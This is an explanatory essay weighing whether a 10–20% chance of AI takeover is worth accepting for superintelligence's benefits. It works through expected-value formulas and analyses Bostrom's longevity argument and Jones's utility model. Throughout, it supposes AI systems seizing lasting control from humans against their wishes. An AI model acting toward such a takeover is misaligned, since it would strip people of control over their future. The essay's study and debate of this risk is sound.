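# Is an 80 to 90 percent chance of avoiding AI takeover good enough to go ahead?

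## The gamble and how to calculate its expected value

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying to, and many people in the field believe that building it could end with AI taking control of the world from humans, or with everyone dead. Some of them put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent and still favour going ahead, because they expect success to bring enormous benefits. Whether they are right depends partly on what AI is likely to do, but more on how people should choose when the same decision could lead to a very large gain or an irreversible loss.

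Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later set up a rival AI developer, xAI, now part of his company SpaceX, has made the argument briefly. At a conference in March 2024, he put the chance that AI will end humanity at "about 10% or 20% or something like that". He added, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". In February 2025, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that a good outcome was 80 percent likely, with "only 20% chance of annihilation", a line included in the campaign group ControlAI's collection of statements by industry leaders. The sports site Sportskeeda quoted more of the exchange, in which Musk said he expected the future to be either "super awesome or super bad".

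Rogan did not like the odds. Sportskeeda reported that in another episode he compared them to Russian roulette with two bullets in ten chambers. The two men reacted differently to the same number, one cheerfully and the other nervously, so a more accurate number would not necessarily have made them agree.

Musk's estimate has stayed in the same range since. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, reported it again that October, when xAI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion. By September 2026 Musk put the chance of a good outcome at 90 percent and of a bad one at 10 percent, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026). His tone has changed more than his estimate. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of his July interview with The Economist, he says that he sees no way to stop AI, and that even if there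 were a stop button "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for all. If nothing can stop AI, there is no decision to make, so there is nothing to calculate. But the remark about the button is about what people should do if they did have a choice, and an expected-value calculation can test that.

### The terms

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by ControlAI, defines superintelligence strictly, as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. The argument about risk needs only the looser definition, AI that is far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks.

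An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Because the control is lasting, people could not learn from the mistake and try again. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, said in January 2026 that if AI does take over, "there's no coming back". Extinction, the death of all humans, is one possible result of a takeover, and the two are easy to confuse. Musk spoke to Rogan of "annihilation", but went on to describe a miserable future under an all-powerful, oppressive AI, in which people would still be alive.

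In the Economist interview, Musk thought humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, just as chimpanzees could not be in charge of people, but he also called "amazing abundance" the most likely outcome. His 80 or 90 percent is therefore the chance that life goes well under AI that humans do not control, rather than the chance that humans stay in charge. Whether such AI control would count as a takeover depends on whether people had wanted it.

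People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. By "doom" some mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Musk's range is not unusual. Axios gives 10 to 20 percent for Hinton and 10 to 25 percent for Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, though these figures do not all measure the probability of the same event.

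Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket that pays £100 with probability 0.8, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £80. That is the average payout over many draws, so it is a fair guide for somebody who buys tickets every week. Humanity would take this gamble only once, so the average may not be the right guide here, but most of the arguments for going ahead rely on it.

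### The break-even risk

The simplest version of the calculation has three outcomes. Let S be the value of the future if superintelligence goes well, Q the value of the status quo, in which nobody ever builds it, and T the value of the future after a catastrophe. Let p be the probability of catastrophe. Any of the definitions of doom works for p, as long as T uses the same definition.

Never building has the value Q. Going ahead gives S with probability 1 − p and T with probability p, so its expected value is

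(1 − p) × S + p × T, which equals S − p × (S − T).

Going ahead is better when this exceeds Q. Moving the terms around, and assuming that success is better than catastrophe, gives

p < (S − Q) / (S − T).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead and never building have equal expected value. By this rule, the gamble is worth taking only when the actual risk is lower.

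Suppose the status quo is worth 1, catastrophe is worth 0 and success is worth S. The break-even risk of catastrophe is then (S − 1)/S. Equivalently, at a risk of p, the gamble has a higher expected value than the status quo if S is greater than 1/(1 − p). Success must therefore be worth more than 1.25 times the status quo at a 20 percent risk, and more than about 1.11 times at a 10 percent risk.

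| Value of success (status quo = 1, catastrophe = 0) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | about 5% |
| 1.11 | about 10% |
| 1.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

Only the distances between the three values affect the result, so the calculation doesn't require one future to be literally "1.25 times" as good as another. The choice of scale doesn't matter, just as choosing Celsius or Fahrenheit doesn't affect which of two days is warmer. A success worth 1.25 would add a quarter as much as a catastrophe would take away, which is the gain needed to break even at a 20 percent risk. At a 10 percent risk, the gain has to be only a ninth of the loss.

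Musk's conclusion can therefore look obvious to anyone who expects superintelligence to end disease and poverty, since they will probably think that it adds more than a quarter to the value of what people now have. But the lower rows of the table should make them uneasy. Someone who thinks success would be worth a hundred times the status quo, a modest figure to some enthusiasts, should by the same rule accept a 98 percent chance of catastrophe. Hardly anyone would, so either such people do not really value success that highly, or something is wrong with the rule or the comparison.

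Q should reflect how life would change without superintelligence. People would still age and die, medicine would keep improving, and the background risk of war or pandemic would remain. Setting T at 0 is also a choice, since a takeover that people survived might be worth more than 0 and a cruel one might be worth less.

S is an average over many kinds of success. In Musk's version, goods and services are so plentiful by 2036 that money has lost its purpose. Vinod Khosla, an investor who is also very optimistic about AI, replied that this would happen "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). He worries that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces economic instability. Suppose that widely shared abundance is worth 2 and that abundance for a few is worth 1 overall, the same as the status quo.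 If the two are equally likely, S is 1.5 and the break-even risk drops from 50 percent to 33 percent, even though AI is no more dangerous than before.

There is also no obvious way to measure S. Asking people for the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept in return for success would be circular. If they said 20 percent, S would have to be 1.25, and the formula would then give 20 percent as the highest acceptable risk. The formula is useful only if S comes from somewhere else, such as an estimate of the years of life that success would add or of the extra income it would bring.

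### What a positive expected outcome is better than

People who favour going ahead sometimes argue that "the expected outcome is positive". This can mean at least three things, some of them much stronger claims than others.

A positive expected value can mean that going ahead is better than nothing existing at all. If catastrophe has a value of 0 and success has any positive value, every gamble with some chance of success meets this standard. But it can still be worse than leaving things alone. If leaving things alone is worth 1, success is worth 1.1, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, the expected value of going ahead is 0.8 × 1.1, or 0.88, which is positive but less than 1.

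"Good enough" can also mean that going ahead is better than never building superintelligence, which is the comparison used in the break-even formula. The gamble worth 0.88 fails this test. A gamble with an 80 percent chance of a success worth 2 passes comfortably, since its expected value is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

Or it can mean that going ahead is better than the best available alternative, and one alternative is to build superintelligence later. If success is still worth 2 and the risk is still 20 percent, going ahead now is worth 0.8 × 2, or 1.6. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that some years of further safety work would halve the risk, but the delay would lose benefits worth 0.05. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.05, or 1.75, so going ahead now would be a mistake even though it is far better than never building. If the delay lost benefits worth 0.3 instead, waiting would be worth 1.5 and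 going ahead now would be better.

The same formula covers this case if the value of the best alternative replaces Q. With an alternative worth 1.75, the break-even risk is (2 − 1.75)/2, or 12.5 percent, compared with 50 percent when the alternative is never building the AI. For a person who puts the danger at 20 percent and values success at twice the status quo, going ahead is therefore better than never building the AI but worse than the alternative worth 1.75.

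Only the comparison with the best alternative settles a decision. To choose one option is to give up the others, and the cost of choosing it is the best thing given up. An option that beats the best of its rivals beats all of them, never building included. An option that beats never building may still lose to something else. The Economist's interviewer asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of exploding, and he said yes. That could be a sensible answer from a man who badly wants to reach Mars and has one rocket. It would be a strange one if a safer rocket were due to fly the following year. (A passenger also boards a rocket by choice, which is not how most people would come to be aboard this one.)

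It is unclear from Musk's two statements which comparison he had in mind. "Outweighs" might mean that the good scenario is more probable, or that it is better on average once its value is counted. His later remark about the stop button is based on "the most likely outcome", which is a weaker test than a comparison with either the status quo or waiting. The gamble worth 0.88 is a bad bet even though it has a four in five chance of an improvement.

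The alternatives also have to be available, and that depends on who is choosing. A single company that expects its rivals to build superintelligence at the same risk may reason that holding back would not change the outcome, so its best alternative also has an expected value of 1.6. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, rejected this as a reason for Musk to build, saying in TechRadar's report that uncontrolled superintelligence is equally bad whoever makes it. Both points can be true, because competition can make one company's restraint useless without making the gamble any better for the world. If governments can act together, they have options that no company has, and their choice matters most here.

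### Whose interests count

The values in the formula also depend on whose lives we count. A person-affecting view, as the term is used in this debate, counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future people. The choice between these views can reverse the answer. Without some great advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die, most within a century, so on a person-affecting view the status quo is rather bleak and a technology that might greatly lengthen life has a lot to add. On an impersonal view, the status quo also includes all the generations who would be born without superintelligence. Extinction would prevent all those lives, while a delay of some decades might reduce the value of the long future very little.

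### Where the positions part

Some people would go ahead soon because they think success is worth far more than the status quo and that waiting also has victims. Others would accept a risk of this size only for certain benefits, so that a much longer life might justify it but greater wealth would not. A third group wants superintelligence, or does not rule it out, but would wait because they expect better odds later. In remarks listed by ControlAI, Sam Harris, a philosopher and podcaster, said in 2023 that he would pause development, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said in 2024 that nobody should be inventing such a system until they can prove it safe. A fourth group holds that nobody may put everyone else's life at stake without their consent, however high the expected value, so they need not dispute any number in the table.

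The others disagree about p and about the other numbers in the calculation. They differ over how much success would add, what kind of benefit it would be, and whether to count future generations. They also differ over how bad a takeover would be, since it would not necessarily kill people. Some of the disagreement is about the method, including whether a figure of 10 to 20 percent is reliable enough to use in a calculation and whether an average is a sensible guide to a gamble that humanity can take only once. Those who would wait also have to show that the extra years would make AI safer.

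## The case for going ahead: longer lives for people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, and a decision never to build superintelligence would do nothing to stop that. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a detailed case for accepting a large risk from this fact. Bostrom is a philosopher, formerly at Oxford, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to make AI takeover a serious subject. Much of his earlier work was about protecting the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Here he takes a person-affecting view instead. (He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens or the possibility that we live in a simulation.)

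### Surgery and roulette

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, just as most people who have ever lived have already died.

Comparisons with Russian roulette, like the one Joe Rogan made, leave out the risk of not going ahead, because somebody who refuses to play roulette goes home in good health. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much larger risk on a single day, but if it works, the patient gets many more years in better health. A 20 percent chance of dying during surgery would be appalling odds for a healthy person, but this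 patient might sensibly accept them.

Bostrom is right that the status quo is not safe. But the patient in his surgery analogy has months to live, while the average person alive today has about 40 years, which is enough time to look for a better surgeon. Bostrom recognizes this, and he uses his more elaborate models to study how long to wait.

### The go/no-go model

In his simplest model, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, measuring both in expected years of life. If it is never launched, people live another 40 years on average, a figure he gets by subtracting the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding. If a launch goes wrong, everyone dies immediately.

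He assumes that if it goes well, rejuvenation medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Between 0.05 and 0.08 percent of such people die each year. At a constant 0.07 percent a year, a person would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

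(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. This is the break-even formula again, with success worth 35 times the status quo.

Bostrom also gives a general version. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life in the two cases. If the yearly risk never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so 40 years corresponds to a risk of 2.5 percent a year. Multiplying life expectancy by quality gives q₀/m₀ without superintelligence and q₁/m₁ after a success. Launching is better if

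(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀, or x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

In this formula, making life twice as good counts as much as making it twice as long. The first two rows below are Bostrom's, and the third applies his formula to a smaller gain.

| Remaining life expectancy after success (40 years without it) | Break-even risk if life is as good as now | If life is twice as good | If life is ten times as good |
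|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 50 years | 20.0% | 60.0% | 92.0% |

### How small a gain is enough

For anyone who puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, the 60-year row matters more than the 1,400-year row. If ageing is too hard even for a superintelligence, and success adds only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk is 33 percent, so going ahead at a risk of 10 to 20 percent still raises life expectancy.

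At a 20 percent risk, launching is justified only if success raises life expectancy above 40/0.8, or 50 years, a gain of more than ten years. At a 10 percent risk, the gain has to be about four and a half years.

Ten extra years of life for the average living person, beyond what ordinary medicine would have added, is a lot to expect of any technology. But it is a far smaller claim than the end of ageing, and someone who finds the 1,400-year figure ridiculous would still need a separate argument against the ten years.

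The required gain also depends on a person's age. At a 20 percent risk, it is a quarter of the years the person has left. Someone with four years left needs one more, while a young adult with 60 years left needs 15 more.

### The old, the sick and the poor

If they think only of themselves, people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than comfortable people do, because they have less to lose and more to gain. The old and the ill are also less able to wait for better odds.

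Economists who design measures of social welfare often give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this weighting strengthens the case for speed. He says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, and so less reason to wait, although their younger populations narrow the gap.

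Whether old people are worse off is less obvious, because an 80-year-old has few years left but has already had many. Bostrom thinks the best measure is the total length of a life. His example is two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 from a genetic condition unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. It seems wrong to give the 10-year-old the stronger claim just because he has lived less so far. If total length is what counts, people around 80 have the worst prospects in rich countries, because the young can expect decades of further medical progress. The weighting therefore again favours an early launch. He doesn't think the answer is obvious in poor countries, where many infants die.

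All of this assumes that the treatment reaches the people whose need for it justified the risk. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live for 1,400 years. The average human life would then become a little over four hours longer, clearly too little to justify the gamble.

But the case for going ahead could hold even if very few people had access. If about 0.7 percent of people got the full 1,400 years and everybody else got nothing, average life expectancy would reach 50. By the go/no-go rule, a risk just under 20 percent would then be worth taking, although more than 99 percent of people would face it for no benefit. A prioritarian should strongly object to that outcome. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would benefit, so his appeal to the interests of the poor depends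 on a fair distribution that he does not try to establish.

### The full cup

Some people think that dying at 40 is a tragedy but living far beyond 70 adds little, because by then a person has had a full life. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would justify a significantly longer wait. Success would be worth less, since many of the extra years would add little. The young would also have more to lose than the old, because they have not yet had their 70 years, and giving priority to the worse off would now mean favouring the young.

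A rough calculation shows how much the full cup view weakens the argument from longer life. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years that still count without superintelligence (37 is an invented figure, but not an unreasonable one). Success can add at most three years, so the break-even risk is 3/40, or 7.5 percent, and a risk of 10 to 20 percent is too high. But if success also made life twice as good, the 40 years would be worth 80 of today's, and the break-even risk would be about 54 percent. So on the full cup view, longer life alone doesn't justify the gamble, but a large enough improvement in the quality of life could.

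Bostrom thinks people who say that 70 or 80 years is enough confuse age with the things that now come with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. They may be imagining more years of decline. If people's health were restored, and their friends and family could also expect to live longer, he sees no reason why life should lose its value at 70.

He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old and sick people want to go on living, but very little evidence that a person's nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as their ninetieth, as the 97 percent figure requires. Bostrom drops the assumption that all years count equally in his later models. The smaller gain of 10 or 20 years depends much less on that assumption.

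### Whether success would bring rejuvenation

Bostrom's model assumes the figure of 1,400 years, and his calculations don't confirm it. He told the forum that he picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy rises even at high levels of AI risk. News coverage can obscure this. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) presented the figure as something AI could eventually help to achieve, although it called the estimate theoretical.

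The argument can still hold even if a life expectancy of 1,400 years is unlikely. Suppose a benign superintelligence would probably fail to cure ageing, and that life expectancy would stay at 40 years if it failed. A 0.7 percent chance of the full 1,400 years would be enough to justify a 20 percent risk of death, by the same arithmetic as for unequal access.

That robustness is a reason for suspicion. One critic on the forum wrote that, by the same analysis, every previous generation should have gambled everything on very thin hopes of immortality. With a break-even risk of 97 percent, a plan with a 4 percent chance of success and a 96 percent chance of killing everyone would be worth trying. Earlier generations had no technology with even that much promise, but it's hard to believe they should have taken such a bet if somebody had offered it.

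Timing is a bigger problem, especially for the argument about the old and the sick. Bostrom points out, in discussing AI that falls short of superintelligence, that new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach the whole world. A superintelligence might shorten both stages, but he does not estimate by how much. If a cure took ten years to arrive, many of the people with the most urgent reason to launch would face the risk of takeover and die before they could benefit.

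Another commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates the chance of reaching the same goal by other means, such as ordinary research on ageing. Bostrom replied that progress there has been slow, and that a breakthrough would be a good reason to wait longer for superintelligence. At a 20 percent risk, the objection justifies never building superintelligence only if people alive today have an almost 80 percent chance of getting their 1,400 years without it. A much smaller chance could justify a delay.

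### What people want besides more years

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on the forum that ordinary people want things the model does not count. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom answered each of these points, some better than others. He said that concern for children does favour waiting, but that people also love their parents, who need the treatment sooner. In the paper he judges that the two may roughly cancel out. On understanding the world, he said that most people already live among devices they can't explain, and that AI might help. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he had set aside and might never write.

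This omission matters a great deal when one of the two outcomes is human extinction. Parents' and children's concerns for each other cancel out only if both are already alive. A woman's hope for grandchildren isn't offset in this way, because the grandchildren don't exist yet. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper about how extinction risk affects people's choices, points out that unless people are purely selfish, they can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, and that extinction takes away this consolation. In the go/no-go model, ordinary death and death by extinction differ only in the number of years each person loses.

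Even a little concern for later generations can lead to a much longer wait before launch. One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's basic timing model for a case in which the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. In this model, a purely self-interested person would launch after about eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up 10 percent of that for the sake of future people would wait 11 years and have a life expectancy of 1,008 years.

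A defender of the paper questioned whether people care even that much, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. But people who don't see extinction as uniquely bad could still be willing to give up a tenth of an enormous lifespan to prevent it.

### What the 97 percent shows

Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies when superintelligence is launched. A critic on the forum replied that, if the two are interchangeable, a 97 percent chance that everybody dies is no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because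 it will probably leave no survivors to have children.

Bostrom answered that he had not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is "acceptable". The model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below that level. It leaves out how the years are distributed among people and the possibility that each extra year is worth less than the one before. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. The critic's lottery would also leave people with radically unequal lives, which some people mind even when everybody had the same chance.

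These are fair points, although Bostrom's own tables are headed "Acceptable AI-risk", so readers can understandably take them that way. His answer also concedes a lot, because if higher life expectancy doesn't make a 97 percent risk acceptable, it doesn't automatically make a 20 percent risk acceptable either. The critic's comparison applies at 20 percent too, where it means killing about 1.6 billion people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would surely refuse, and anyone defending the 20 percent gamble has to explain why it is different. The distinction between killing and allowing progress may partly explain this, but it is harder to apply to the people who would launch the system, since they would be doing more than allowing progress.

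### Reading the model as advice

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his views about AI, was dismayed by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that it leaves out what people actually want. He writes that if you ask an average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they won't say 95 percent, 20 percent, or even 1 percent, but will think the question is crazy.

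He has no survey to support this, and people's first reactions to strange offers are a poor guide. The same person might accept a 20 percent risk from an operation if a doctor explained what would happen without it. Häggström anticipates this reply and calls it a kind of paternalism, because it replaces what people say they want with what the model implies they should want. He would also require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom doesn't discuss in the paper. On the forum, Bostrom said that the patient presumably makes the final decision in the surgery example, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can still help.

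Häggström's other criticism is about how people will use the argument. He calls the restriction to people alive today a "deniability clause". He fears that readers will conclude that the world should hurry, and that if anyone objects, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. The thought that policymakers might take the paper literally gives Häggström nightmares.

Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and in the second sentence of the abstract, which Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, quoted in full in its post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). But he does not always repeat it where it matters. He writes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy. In the PDF he writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon,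 while in the forum version he writes "becomes plausible".

He told Kulveit that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight alongside other views, so it is worth knowing what it implies. He also conceded that people might well quote the paper loosely. The paper's conclusion states that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". For readers who want a practical upshot anyway, he then offers the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then being ready to slow down before using it fully. The go/no-go model can't support either half of that motto, because it doesn't include the option of launching later.

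## Why the kind of benefit matters: wealth or longer life

Bostrom's formula values making life twice as good as much as making it twice as long, and it sets no limit on how good life can become. But the abundance Musk predicts would mainly make people richer, and extra money does less for people the more they already have. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers an AI that would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone at launch. On fairly ordinary assumptions, the break-even risk is just under 5 percent if the AI brings only wealth, and 29 percent if it also halves the death rate.

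### Why wealth runs into a ceiling

Economists use "utility" to mean how good a year of life is for the person living it. Each extra dollar a person spends usually adds less utility than the one before, an effect called diminishing marginal utility. For example, a thousand dollars can transform a poor family's year, while a rich family may hardly notice it.

The number γ (gamma) measures how sharply the graph of utility against consumption curves, and so how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person consumes more. When consumption doubles, that value falls to half its previous level if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

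If γ is exactly 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can go on rising forever. (Economists call this log utility, because utility rises with the logarithm of consumption.) If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the last. When the first doubling adds 1/2, the next ones add 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the total never exceeds 1 however rich people become. Any γ above 1 produces a ceiling of this kind. The standard formula is

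u(c) = M − c^(1−γ) / (γ − 1),

where c is consumption and M is the ceiling. As c grows, the term after the minus sign shrinks towards 0.

To find out how close people already are to the ceiling, Jones needs to know how much better it is to be alive than dead. He estimates this from the value of a statistical life, a figure governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Jones uses about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or $250,000 for each year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what the average person consumes in it.

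With the utility of death set to 0, today's American consumption set to 1 and γ set to 2, this makes utility equal to 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. The average American's utility is 6 now, would be 6.5 if their consumption doubled, and could never exceed 7. In Bostrom's terms, no amount of money could make a year of that person's life more than a sixth better.

### The break-even risk for wealth alone

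Jones compares launching the AI with never launching it. He assumes that without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. He also discounts the future by another 1 percent a year. The table gives the break-even risks. The row for γ = 1.5 is not in his paper but follows from his formulas.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
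|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 17% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption is the extreme case of Musk's world in which money has lost its purpose. At γ = 2 it raises the break-even risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, and there is a short formula that explains why. Let v be the value of a year of life in years of consumption (6), g the growth rate without AI (2 percent), and r the discount rate plus the death rate (also 2 percent). If the death rate stays the same, the break-even risk for infinite consumption is

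1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g/r).

With γ at 2, this is 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or 7.1 percent. The 1/7 is the share of the possible utility that people don't have yet. The 1/2 is there because ordinary growth, without any AI, would close half of that gap when counted over the whole discounted future.

If γ is 2 or more, wealth alone doesn't justify a risk of 10 to 20 percent, even if the wealth is infinite and arrives on the first day. If γ is close to 1, wealth justifies a risk much higher than 20 percent. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls this result "unappealing" and thinks it fits with economists' usual preference for a γ above 1.

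But plausible values of γ lie between these cases. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, treat 1.5 as realistic, citing published estimates of people's risk aversion. For infinite consumption at γ = 1.5, the formula gives 1/4 × 2/3, or 16.7 percent. The range from 10 to 20 percent corresponds to γ between about 1.8 and 1.4. Nobody can measure γ that precisely for one person, and it is far from obvious that a number describing how individuals feel about money should also determine how much risk humanity takes.

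The break-even risk also depends on the value assigned to a year of life. In later work Jones puts American consumption at $56,000 a year, so a year of life valued at $250,000 is worth about four and a half years of consumption. At γ = 2, this raises the break-even risk for infinite consumption to about 9 percent.

New products may also raise the ceiling itself, an objection by the economist Philip Trammell that Tom Houlden mentions in *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a post extending Jones's paper. Someone with infinite wealth today can live better than someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago, who could not have bought antibiotics at any price. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, and it would otherwise have stayed at 7, the break-even risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 would rise from 7.1 to about 19 percent. I expect a superintelligence to invent many things that people can't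 buy now, so this is a serious weakness in the case against gambling for wealth.

### Why longer life escapes it

The ceiling limits how good one year can be, so people can still gain by living more years. Somebody who lives twice as long can enjoy today's living standards for twice as long. Jones says in slides from August 2025 that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television, but they do need more years to enjoy what they have.

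The gain is also in the same units as the loss. Extinction takes away years of life and a cure for cancer adds them, so γ has little effect on the comparison. In the table, halving the death rate raises the break-even risk to between 26 and 30 percent whether γ is 2 or 3 and whether growth is fast or infinite. If the AI halved the death rate without speeding up growth, the break-even risk at γ = 2 would still be about 26 percent, so nearly all of the 29 percent comes from the longer lives.

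A smaller medical gain would also be enough. With 10 percent growth and γ at 2, taking a 20 percent risk breaks even if life expectancy rises from 100 to about 145, and taking a 10 percent risk breaks even if it rises to about 112. At 20 percent, Jones's model requires a larger gain than Bostrom's simplest model, where a quarter more life is enough, because Jones gives less weight to years that are further away. The requirement is still far below the 1,400 years Bostrom uses to reach his 97 percent figure.

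Because births continue in the model, a lower death rate also means a larger population. But the same equations describe one person who discounts their own future by 1 percent a year, so the results in the table don't depend on counting anyone who isn't alive yet. (With a much lower discount rate, future people can change them a great deal.)

Jones gives little argument for expecting the medical gain. He writes that an AI able to raise growth to 10 percent "would surely" produce innovations that reduce mortality, and then assumes that the death rate halves. That may well be right, but the 29 percent figure also depends on people having no safer way to get the same medicine. In his slides, Jones asks whether developers should concentrate on narrow AI, for example in medical research. If such a system had already halved the death rate at no risk, building the dangerous AI would add only faster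 growth, and at γ = 2 the break-even risk would fall from 29 percent to about 4 percent.

### What the model leaves out

Jones says he isn't trying to give an exact answer and lists several omissions. Spending on safety might reduce the risk, and it might be best to delay the AI until the risk can't be lowered any further. His calculation would apply only at that point.

Jones's most important omission is in how he counts extinction. Like Bostrom, he treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people feel the two are different, and that this could justify a lower cutoff for acceptable risk.

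Extinction might be worse than the loss of all the individual lives it ends, because it also ends families, cultures and everything people hoped would outlast them. If it were twice as bad, the break-even risk with 10 percent growth, a halved death rate and γ at 2 would fall from 29 to 17 percent. That is within the 10 to 20 percent range for takeover risk, so even the medical case for going ahead would no longer be clear. For wealth alone, the break-even risk would be about 2.5 percent.

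### Running the AI for a while

In a simpler model, Jones lets people choose how long to run the AI before shutting it down. Each year of running it adds 10 percent to consumption and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. They should keep going until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Because the growth rate is ten times the yearly risk, the benefit of another year's growth then equals the expected loss from extinction.

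With log utility, the value of life takes 40 years to rise from 6 to 10 times consumption. By then people are 55 times richer and have taken a one in three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, life becomes more valuable much faster as people get richer, so they stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having taken a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent rather than 1, the stopping point is five times consumption, which Americans have already passed, so they should never switch the AI on, even with log utility. Jones says these yearly risks are "completely made up", which is fine for an illustration, but doubling the yearly risk cuts the total risk worth taking in the log case from one in three to zero, so that case is little help to anyone unsure of the odds.

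On this model, poorer people should want to run the AI for longer than richer people, because extra money benefits them more. At γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, someone with half the average American consumption would want to run it for about 11 years, at a total risk of about 11 percent. Anyone who consumes more than 1.57 times the average should not want to start. The people running AI companies therefore have less reason than poorer people to accept the risk for greater wealth. Jones wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs are simply "not very risk averse".

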